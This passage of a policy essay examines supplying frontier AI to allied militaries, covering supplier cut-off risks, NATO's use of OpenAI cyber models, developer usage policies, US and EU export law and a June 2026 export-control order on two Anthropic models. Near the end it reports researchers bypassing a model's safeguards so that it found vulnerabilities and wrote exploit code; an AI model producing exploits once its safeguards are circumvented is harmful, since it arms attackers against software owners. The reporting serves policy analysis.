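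An earlier case involved the company instead of the government. By his own account, Musk refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to activate Starlink around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, because he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major act of war. A military service under US government control later made Ukraine less dependent on Musk's judgement but more dependent on the White House.

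A supplier of hosted AI could restrict a military customer in a similarly selective way. It could slow the service down, substitute a weaker model, or block questions about targets inside Russia while still answering questions about logistics. The customer might not know at first whether the problem was deliberate or a technical fault. Ukrainian officials faced the same uncertainty and spent 14 and 15 October calling the White House, State Department and Pentagon to find out the cause, while their drones had to fly without a reliable connection.

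A model installed on the ally's own isolated network cannot fail in this way, but the ally would still need new versions. In Epoch AI's figures, China has been seven months behind the United States on average. If that gap held and the ally lost access to new versions, Chinese models would match the ally's within about seven months and then surpass them. Unlike Ukraine in October, the ally would have time to look for another supplier.

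The power to cut off a customer lets a supplier stop an ally from using a model to bomb civilians or spy on journalists. A government needs some control after delivery if it wants to enforce conditions on use, but it can use the same control to pressure an ally over refineries or trade. Clear rules about when a supplier may intervene, with advance notice and an independent party to hear complaints, would separate these two uses better than a promise of good faith.

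Ukraine was also in a worse position than most allies are, because it was fighting a large war and had few substitutes for Starlink. But the Pentagon had three other American suppliers and chose when to switch, and it still needed about seven months to replace Claude. A ministry with a single supplier would probably take longer.

### What allies can do about it

The cheapest response is to bargain. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst who writes about countries without frontier developers of their own, recommends that they negotiate the terms on which they import American AI. A ministry could ask to have the AI installed on its own territory, with a minimum notice period before any cut-off and a right to keep using the last version it received. Some allies have a lot to bargain with. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and South Korean companies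 make much of the memory that AI chips need.

A contract with an American company doesn't bind the American government. Only an agreement between governments could, and a determined president might break even that. Allies could threaten to retaliate with their own exports, but withholding chipmaking machines or memory chips would hurt the American developers they want to buy from. Allies that bargain for access are therefore more likely to get advance notice and compensation than a guaranteed supply.

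Allies could instead build a frontier model together. Researchers at Oxford have drawn up a blueprint for a multinational project, and Leicht estimates that a joint effort to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. The annual cost would be roughly 0.4 percent of the combined economic output of the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea, and less than a fifth of the $650 billion that big American technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. The allies could afford it, but their spending would only match that of one large American company.

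Money might be a smaller obstacle than the project's need for chips that Americans design, scientists whom American companies pay extremely well, and electricity that many European countries lack. People who expect transformative AI by 2028 would also consider four years too long, because they would expect the contest to be largely decided before the joint model arrived.

The joint project's model would have to be quite capable to be worth the price. Allies can already download open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by several months, and nobody can switch those off from abroad. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, though, and a defence ministry may suspect hidden flaws in them. If the joint model fell further behind than the open-weight ones, its main advantage would be that allies could trust it. That has some value to an army, but a much cheaper project could also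 produce a model that allies trust.

Control would also be difficult, because several governments would have to agree on which military uses to permit and which outsiders could buy the model. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build the Eurofighter combat aircraft together, and Germany held up a British sale of it to Saudi Arabia for years before dropping its objection in January 2024. Members of a joint AI project would likewise depend on every partner with a veto instead of on Washington.

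Supporters of an American-led coalition reply that such a project would divide the democracies and waste compute. Advanced chips are scarce, so any chip the allies bought for their own training run would be one fewer for the leading American developers. The allies would spend years relearning what those companies already know. With their own model, they might also feel less need to support American chip controls, which depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

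The complaint about waste is weaker than it looks, because American companies already train several competing frontier models and repeat much of each other's work, and few supporters of a democratic lead propose merging them. One more competitor in an allied country would add some duplication but also insure against an American failure, whether technical or political. The worry about division is more serious, but fear of the leader can also divide a coalition, and the events of June and October gave members reasons for that fear.

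Domestic suppliers offer a smaller form of insurance. France already has its agreement with Mistral, and the German company Helsing makes drones and AI software for European armies. Both still rely on American-designed chips. But if a foreign government blocked further chip sales, the chips already installed would keep working, so the effects would take months or years to appear.

The main drawback of relying on domestic AI is weaker capability, which matters more for some tasks than others. A drone that has to recognise a vehicle after losing its radio link needs a small, reliable model on board, which a European company can build without being at the frontier. A weaker model is a greater disadvantage in finding unknown software flaws, because an attacker with a better model may find them first. An ally could reasonably insist on domestic AI in its weapons, where a sudden cut-off would lead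 to deaths within hours, while importing American models for cyber defence and keeping a weaker substitute ready. It would have to pay for two systems and train its staff on both.

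## The case for supplying allied militaries, and what developers supply now

Supporters of selling American AI models to allies for uses such as cyber defence argue that allies deter attackers together, that allied forces have to work with each other's systems, and that defenders need the tools their attackers will have. They add that if American suppliers refuse, an ally can buy models elsewhere or build its own. The evidence that these models help is fairly good for finding software flaws but thin for almost all uses closer to combat.

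### Deterrence

In the simplest model of deterrence, a state attacks when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *p* is its estimate of the chance of success, *V* is the value it places on success, and *C* is the losses it expects from attacking, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a state values a neighbour's territory at 10 and expects losses of 6 from an invasion. With an 80 percent chance of success, its expected gain is 8, so it attacks. If the neighbour's AI-assisted reconnaissance and drones cut that chance to 50 percent, the expected gain falls to 5 and the state does not attack.

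An attacker can also choose which member of an alliance to attack. Excellent American military AI does little to protect Estonia if Estonian forces cannot hold out until American forces arrive. Supporters therefore want the most exposed members to have good AI too.

The same calculation gives a different result for cyberattacks because they take few resources. If an attempt uses resources worth 0.5 and success is worth 10, an attacker has reason to keep trying even when the chance of success is only 10 percent. Better cyber defence prevents damage but probably deters few attackers. So the deterrence argument mainly supports supplying AI for intelligence, planning, targeting and drones, which include the uses people object to most.

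For AI to deter an attacker, the attacker must also know about it, because the attacker acts on its own estimate of *p*. Planning software is harder to display than tanks, because a government can't easily show a rival how good the software is without revealing how it works.

In *American AI Exports Program* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, offers Ukraine as evidence. It cites the June 2025 strike on Russia's strategic bombers and Ukraine's ability to identify targets quickly with cheap, mass-produced drones. These were successes against a much larger army. But Russia had already invaded, so they show how AI might help in a war and are weak evidence about whether it prevents one. The small models on drones also don't have to come from a frontier developer.

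There is hardly any public evidence on whether a general-purpose model lowers an ally's risk of attack. One of the few relevant experiments, a wargame that the American research institute RAND published in 2020, gives some reason for caution, because the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

### Working with each other's systems

During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, allied aircraft often lacked secure radios compatible with American ones, so crews had to use channels that the enemy could listen to. Supporters of supplying AI to allies fear a similar problem. If American officers have software that sorts a day's reconnaissance reports in minutes while a partner's staff sorts them by hand, the two will struggle to plan together.

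In March 2025, NATO's communications agency bought a NATO version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for the command that runs the alliance's operations. The system uses language models, among other tools, to help with planning and targeting. The purchase took about six months, which is very fast for NATO. Allied commanders evidently want such a system, but there is little public information on whether it improves their decisions.

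Forces can work together without using the same model, as long as they agree on data formats and procedures. A French unit using Mistral's models could exchange target lists with an American unit using OpenAI's. Depending on one model might even cause problems. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, replacing it took about seven months. An allied force that had built its systems around Claude would have had to replace it too, or no longer use the same model as the Pentagon.

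AI can also make joint operations harder if some allies adopt it much faster than others, a problem that *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* raised in 2020. In NATO operations, each country can refuse to take part in a strike that its own rules forbid. Suppose American software proposes 100 targets a day and an ally's lawyers can properly review only 20. The ally must then delay the operation, approve targets it has not checked, or leave the strikes to the Americans.

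Supporters could reply that this is a reason to supply the slower ally as well. That would help, but the ally would also need usable data, trained staff and more lawyers, which no AI developer can supply. If only the richest allies could make good use of frontier models, selling them to every ally might widen the gap within the alliance.

### The tools attackers have

The cyber defence argument is stronger. OpenAI points out in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* that the capabilities that help defenders find and fix flaws also help attackers. It therefore opposes limiting models with these capabilities to a small group of approved partners. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, the company would rather equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt.

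An OpenAI official said that attackers "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". This makes it hard to justify refusing to supply an ally for fear of spreading dangerous capabilities. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks by itself, so refusing would not hinder most attackers.

Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, which an ally can also download, are four to seven months behind frontier models on hacking tasks. An ally with access to a frontier model could use those months to search its own software for flaws and install fixes. This is probably the most direct benefit an ally can get from a democratic lead, but only if someone supplies the model. The argument supports supplying AI for code review, testing and repair, but not for targeting, where a few months' delay does not expose the ally in the same way.

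### OpenAI's work with NATO

OpenAI's relationship with NATO is the best-documented case of a frontier developer supplying a foreign military customer. Techzine, a technology news site, described early talks in March 2026, days after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Altman had given the impression that the talks covered all of NATO's networks, but a spokesperson corrected him, saying OpenAI was considering only the unclassified ones. The two sides had no agreement at that point.

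In April OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, on its GPT-5.4-Cyber model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). In September OpenAI gave Ukraine access to Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Gives Ukraine Daybreak AI Tools to Defend Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to protect civilian systems.

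The NATO work became public on 17 November. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) describes how NATO's communications agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to cybersecurity models through Daybreak. The institutions use the models to review code, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes. France's cyber agency and national agencies in Germany and Poland also have access, as does ENISA, the European Union's cyber agency.

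NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. AI agents can reach totals this large quickly because the model typically rereads its earlier work at every step. If an agent rereads 100,000 tokens at each of 100 steps, one task uses 10 million. At that rate, 300 billion tokens would cover 30,000 tasks a month, or about 1,000 a day.

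That is more than a small trial, but heavy use doesn't show how much NATO gained, since a badly designed agent uses more tokens than a good one. "Up to" suggests the number is a peak, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify the period. OpenAI has not published how many flaws NATO found, how many attacks it stopped, or whether it worked faster than before.

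The published results come from civilian agencies. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, all of which have fixes available. ENISA and the EU institutions' own security team also reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent of them, or about 84. That is a low false alarm rate, but OpenAI gave no separate rate for its own models. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) adds that the review tested source code, not live applications, so some of the flaws may be hard to exploit in practice.

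Poland's computer emergency team has a more convincing result. It used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had seen. Armed forces also depend on commercial network equipment, so work like this could well help them, even when a civilian agency does it.

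At the Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, NATO soldiers and cyber specialists built AI agents for cyber operations and tested them with OpenAI's help, as Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*. The training emphasised human oversight. Crossed Swords has traditionally trained "red teams", who play the attacker, so some of the skills it teaches are offensive. Defenders need to practise against realistic attacks, but here a programme for "authorized" defensive work comes close to training people to attack with AI.

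NATO may also choose another supplier, although early access gives OpenAI an advantage. Dylan Browne, the head of NATO's communications agency, said that experience with the models would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions" and decide what to buy.

### What the developers' policies allow

Few developers directly address foreign armed forces in their public policies. Most restrict uses rather than customers, and several allow privately negotiated exceptions.

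| Developer | Main public rule | Foreign armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No weapons work or battlefield management; some governments can negotiate other terms | No stated rule |
| OpenAI | No weapons development or use; national security work needs approval (policy of October 2025) | No stated rule |
| Google | Principles of 2025 refer to international law and human rights, with no list of banned uses | No stated rule |
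| Meta | Llama's licence bans military use, with exceptions for approved governments | Names the allies it has approved |
| Microsoft | No mass surveillance of civilians | Same rule in every country |
| Palantir | Works with the United States and its allies, and refuses to work for the Chinese Communist Party | Allied forces are a core market |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, among the most detailed, forbids customers to develop or operate software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", to arm drones, or to use Claude for battlefield management. It does not exclude armies as such, so a German officer could use Claude to draft a maintenance schedule. Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the limits to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. The policy does not specify which governments can qualify.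 It does not rule out foreign defence ministries or guarantee allies the same terms as the Pentagon.

Anthropic first announced such exceptions in 2024, when it offered Claude to American intelligence agencies. It gave the example of warning about "potential military activities" early enough for diplomacy to prevent them. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a support page from December 2025, lists what Anthropic considers before it agrees to an exception: whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic, what safeguards are in place, and the "degree of independent and democratic oversight" of the agency and its use of AI.

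These criteria would suit an allied ministry well. A parliament that reviews military intelligence would count in the ministry's favour, whatever the country. But the page covers only models at "AI Safety Level 2", Anthropic's category for models it considers less dangerous, and it keeps the ban on malicious cyber operations. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, as the District Court described them, allowed offensive cyber operations, so the public page is a poor guide to what an important customer can negotiate.

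In June 2025, Anthropic also introduced Claude Gov, which it built exclusively for US national security customers. Amodei considers it important to supply the armed forces of democratic allies, but allies cannot get Claude Gov, the company's main product for classified work. There may be good reasons for this, such as export rules or the cost of separate secure systems, but Anthropic does not explain in its policies how an ally would get an equivalent.

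Meta has been the most explicit about allies. In November 2024 it allowed American defence agencies and the other Five Eyes countries to use its Llama models. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the EU. But Llama is an open-weight model that any army can download, so Meta's approval only gives a ministry legal permission to use it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version for military use.

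Unwritten rules can be a bigger problem than strict ones for a ministry deciding what to build its systems on. A developer that decides case by case can turn down an abusive customer without a diplomatic incident, but it can also change its mind after the ministry has trained its staff. Microsoft, by contrast, has a public rule against mass surveillance that applies to customers of any nationality, and in 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit under that rule.

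### If an ally is refused

American companies and officials often warn that a customer they turn away will go to China. This has happened with armed drones. After the United States declined to sell them to Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, both bought Chinese ones. Turkey, a NATO member, could not buy armed American drones either, so it built its own. It has since exported its Bayraktar TB2 to more than 30 countries, including Ukraine, and the United States has no say over who gets it.

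A frontier AI model costs far more to develop than a drone such as the Bayraktar, so few allies could build their own. A close ally that cannot get the best American model would probably use a weaker one from Mistral or an open-weight model, and would be much less likely to use Huawei's AI in its command systems.

The warning about China is more persuasive for countries that are friendly with both sides. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes the "AI in a box" packages that Alibaba and Huawei sell to less technically advanced markets, which combine Chinese chips, cloud services and ready-made models. A government that runs its ministries on such a package might well extend it to its army. But many people in democracies would worry about how these countries used military AI, so the other reasons for supplying it are weakest for them.

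Another version of the argument is financial. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that very tight export controls would cut American companies off from major foreign markets, slow their development of AI and put the American lead at risk. That is plausible for sales to whole economies, but military sales are small by comparison. Even if NATO used 300 billion tokens every month and paid $10 per million, it would spend $36 million a year. Big American technology companies were expected to invest $650 billion in 2026, roughly 18,000 times as much.

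### The American export programme

The US government has made the market argument into policy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" AI, packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) lists health care, education, agriculture and transport as example sectors for the applications, and does not mention defence.

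When the Department of Commerce invited proposals in March 2026, its under secretary for trade said that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies" (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). The International Trade Administration reported that companies submitted 78 applications (*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In November the department chose a first group of 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.

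Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that American commercial diplomats use the programme to offer foreign governments and other buyers a "menu" of packages. If a buyer chooses one, the sellers get diplomatic support, faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. On 30 November a second route opened for companies that want help with a single deal and do not offer a complete package. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that selection brings government support but not a contract.

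Some of the packages could still reach armed forces. For example, the head of Salesforce's government cloud business leads the company's bid. But the programme has no separate military track, and faster processing does not guarantee approval.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wanted a more military programme. In its November 2025 comment, it proposed giving priority to "frontline democracies" whose technology could help American forces. It named Israel as the ideal partner and also recommended working with Ukraine, Japan and South Korea. Under this proposal, the United States would supply chips and models and learn from systems its partners had tested in war, without paying to develop everything itself.

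The proposal sets strict security conditions. Recipient countries would have to watch for hostile investment, align their export controls with American ones and protect university research from spies. American exporters would have to disclose foreign ownership. The rules would apply to any firm in which an entity directed by a foreign adversary held a stake of at least 10 percent, or at least 5 percent in defence and health care.

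These conditions would make it harder for China to steal what the United States sells. They do not limit how recipients could use the AI. All four countries are democracies, but their armed forces or intelligence services might still use it in ways American voters dislike. The foundation selects partners largely by their usefulness against common enemies. That fits the deterrence argument, but it would give a peaceful democracy far from any front line, such as Portugal, a weaker claim than a country at war.

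American policy has not followed this order of priority. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it had agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Qatar hosts a large American air base, but it is a monarchy, not a frontline democracy. The deal makes sense as a way to keep a rich customer away from Chinese suppliers, but it is harder to justify as a way to put democracies ahead, especially while advanced chips are scarce.

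Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) make a related criticism in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, arguing that the administration should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway. By that standard, selling more models to a rich ally that already buys them achieves little. The programme would do more for the alliance if it helped a poorer member that faces Russia, such as Latvia or Romania, buy a secure system and train the people who run it.

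## The case for export restrictions on AI for foreign militaries

People who want to restrict military exports of AI can trust the ally who is asking and still worry that the model will spread beyond that ally, or that nobody can take it back if the ally's government changes. They also think a company should not decide by itself which armies become stronger. Critics of restriction now take much of their evidence from what happened when the United States used export controls on two frontier models in June 2026.

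### Leaks and changes of government

Theft becomes more likely with every site that holds a copy of the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 5 percent chance each year of stealing them from any one site. If only the developer has a copy, the yearly risk is 5 percent. With ten sites it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and with one site in each of NATO's 32 member countries it is about 81 percent. Real sites also differ in how secure they are, and a thief can pick the weakest.

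Secret transfers of AI models are hard to detect. American arms sales normally forbid the buyer to pass the weapons on without the US government's consent, and inspectors can check serial numbers. But a defence ministry that secretly gives a model's weights to a neighbouring country still has its own copy, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

A customer's government may also change. In the 1970s the United States sold Iran 79 F-14 fighters, which passed to a hostile government after the 1979 revolution. Washington was able to stop supplying spare parts, which gradually grounded many of the aircraft. Model weights do not wear out, so a new government that inherited them would need only working chips to run them.

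A model obtained by a thief or a new regime can still be used to attack organisations after better models appear, because many organisations take years to fix known software flaws. The model will lose value over time, however, and if open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best models, they will soon match it.

These arguments are strong against handing over model weights but much weaker against hosted access, though a military with hosted access can still use the model's outputs to train another model or share its login with others.

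### Who should decide

A missile maker that wants to sell abroad needs a licence from the State Department, and Congress gets advance notice of the largest sales. An AI developer can normally decide alone whether to offer a hosted model to an allied army. The developer profits from the sale and does not see most of the classified intelligence about what the buyer may do.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument and favours giving government the power to block unsafe models. But its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the June order did not follow a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

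The argument is about a government's authority to stop sales, so it doesn't by itself favour stopping them. A government with full power to stop a sale to Poland might well approve it.

### What American law covers

A lawyer advising on the allied ministry's request would first check whether the product is a weapon or a military service, because the State Department controls both under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The department's list of military items includes software and technical data directly related to them. A general-purpose model does not belong on the list merely because an army uses it, but a version built to guide missiles probably does.

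The same regulations cover "defense services", such as training foreign forces or helping foreigners design, repair or use a listed weapon. A developer might therefore sell a ministry an ordinary chatbot without a State Department licence, but need one when its engineers help connect the model to the ministry's air defences. A developer would have to check these rules before doing work like OpenAI's help for NATO soldiers at the Crossed Swords exercise. The rules apply to allies too, although Canada, Britain and Australia have broad exemptions.

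If the arms rules do not apply, the lawyer checks the Commerce Department's rules for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a control list, which exporters use to check whether an item needs a licence for a given destination. Most unlisted items can go to most countries without a licence.

Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on the customer. BIS requires licences for many exports that would otherwise need none if they are going to a "military end user", which includes armed forces, national police and intelligence agencies, or are for a "military end use", which roughly means building the item into a weapon or using it to operate, maintain or produce one. A separate rule covers military intelligence. But these tests apply only to certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela, so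 under American dual-use law a customer's military status mostly matters when the customer belongs to an adversary. The military end-user rule does not restrict exports to the German army, for example.

Finally, BIS can privately notify a company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent these "is informed" letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern specific customers and often come before a broader public rule.

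### Rules written for shipped goods

All of this rests on the assumption in export law that a foreign army gains a capability by receiving something, such as a machine, a blueprint or a program. A foreign defense ministry that uses a hosted model gains the capability but receives only the model's answers.

For years BIS held that such use was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion on rented computing power, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS took the same view of software on an American server, as long as foreign users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. BIS added in a 2016 rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review, that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the technology in it.

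The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual AI answer, such as a set of instructions for a missile part, might count as controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. Export controls could then cover some dangerous answers. But a licensing officer can't review an answer before the model has written it, so the theory offers little help with deciding who may have an account.

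The Remote Access Security Act would let the government extend export controls to remote use of American goods, software or technology, including rented chips, if officials determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, the last step listed in PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

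The bill would settle whether access can be treated like an export, but it might leave open whether a model is an item the export rules cover.

### The weights rule and its replacement

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 briefly placed an explicit control on the weights of what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The threshold was more than 10²⁶ computational operations in training (Faegre Drinker, 2025). A modern AI chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent utilization, would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds to reach that threshold. A developer with 30,000 such chips would need about 96 days.

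The rule left out open-weight models but covered some weights that companies produced abroad with American technology. It came close to what supporters of restriction want because it applied to supply that nobody can reverse.

The Trump administration never enforced it. In May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore the whole rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the entry for weights stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when an interim rule removing it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the interim rule in detail.

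The new rule requires an exporter to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers there.

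BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop foreign customers from evading chip controls by renting computers in third countries. The rule does not apply to an allied ministry with a Claude or ChatGPT account. It also leaves no entry on the control list specifically for frontier model weights. A developer sending weights to an allied ministry would still have to check the arms rules and any private letter from BIS, but the permanent dual-use rules now cover this riskiest form of supply less fully than they did in January 2025.

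### Europe and Britain

The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 works in much the same way. Member states share a control list, and national governments issue the licences. An exporter can also need a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, or the authorities warn it, that the item is for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Britain has kept a similar system since leaving the EU. Neither the EU nor Britain has a general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so a French developer would not normally need an export licence to employ a Japanese engineer in Paris.

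The EU also treats sending software or technology abroad electronically, including by offering it for download, as an export. This definition fits a transfer of model weights better than access to a hosted chatbot. The EU's military end-use rule covers embargoed countries, so it would not apply if Mistral supplied weights to the Japanese armed forces. France would need another basis for controlling that export, such as its controls on specially designed military software. In this respect, European law gives allied armies about as much freedom as American law does.

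### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software.

Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

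At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but exempted lawful permanent residents. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

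Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A billing address in Ohio does not show whether the person typing is American. Many people also use a model through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the controls could also apply to internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the model. Anthropic therefore shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

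Officials gave a different account of how the dispute began. One senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. It is unclear from the public record how much warning Anthropic had.

The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could now restore that model to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained offline.

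On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which is a drawback for the public.

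Anthropic also made four broader commitments. It would give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard. Anthropic presents part of this as an extension of existing work, so not all of it can be attributed to the order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

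### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on the BIS rule on military intelligence, which lets BIS send private letters when an export poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a military-intelligence user in a listed country.

Neither authority fits the letter easily. The second concerns countries such as China and Russia, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement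 on those grounds "without precedent".

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June about procedure under the first authority. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section of the law. They also asked for its technical evidence and asked whether it had tested other models against the same standard.

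Kessler answered part of this at a congressional hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he confirmed the order had not gone through interagency review and argued that it did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. He also said the order rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

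Hosted access may not even count as an export, since BIS still had advisory opinions on its website concluding that it does not. Anthropic might also have argued that the regulations don't cover a widely distributed public product.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide the question. The next developer to receive such a letter, and that developer's foreign customers, will face much the same uncertainty.

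### Early access and the threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a milder, voluntary arrangement. Developers could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. On the day Lutnick sent his second letter, another developer released new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the release as OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

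Kessler said at the July hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. That warning makes the voluntary scheme close to a licence, which is how Conner (2026) describes it in *The Many Open Questions*.

The administration had still not published the framework in October. Conner writes that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. If the framework forbids this kind of access, an ally might have to accept Washington's assessment of a model that its own forces want to use.

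Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic over its contract limits, went further that month. He had become a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, responsible for the government's relationship with AI companies. In an interview described in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), he agreed that export controls were an appropriate response to companies that do not cooperate, and pointed to earlier limits on encryption exports. He also cited the June order as proof that the government would act, claiming that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

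### Equivalent models

Critics of the June order argue that it withheld something anyone could get elsewhere. Anthropic gave the Amazon task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. The order did not cover GPT-5.5, and the US government could not have withdrawn Kimi. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the test's result, but it named the models, so others could check.

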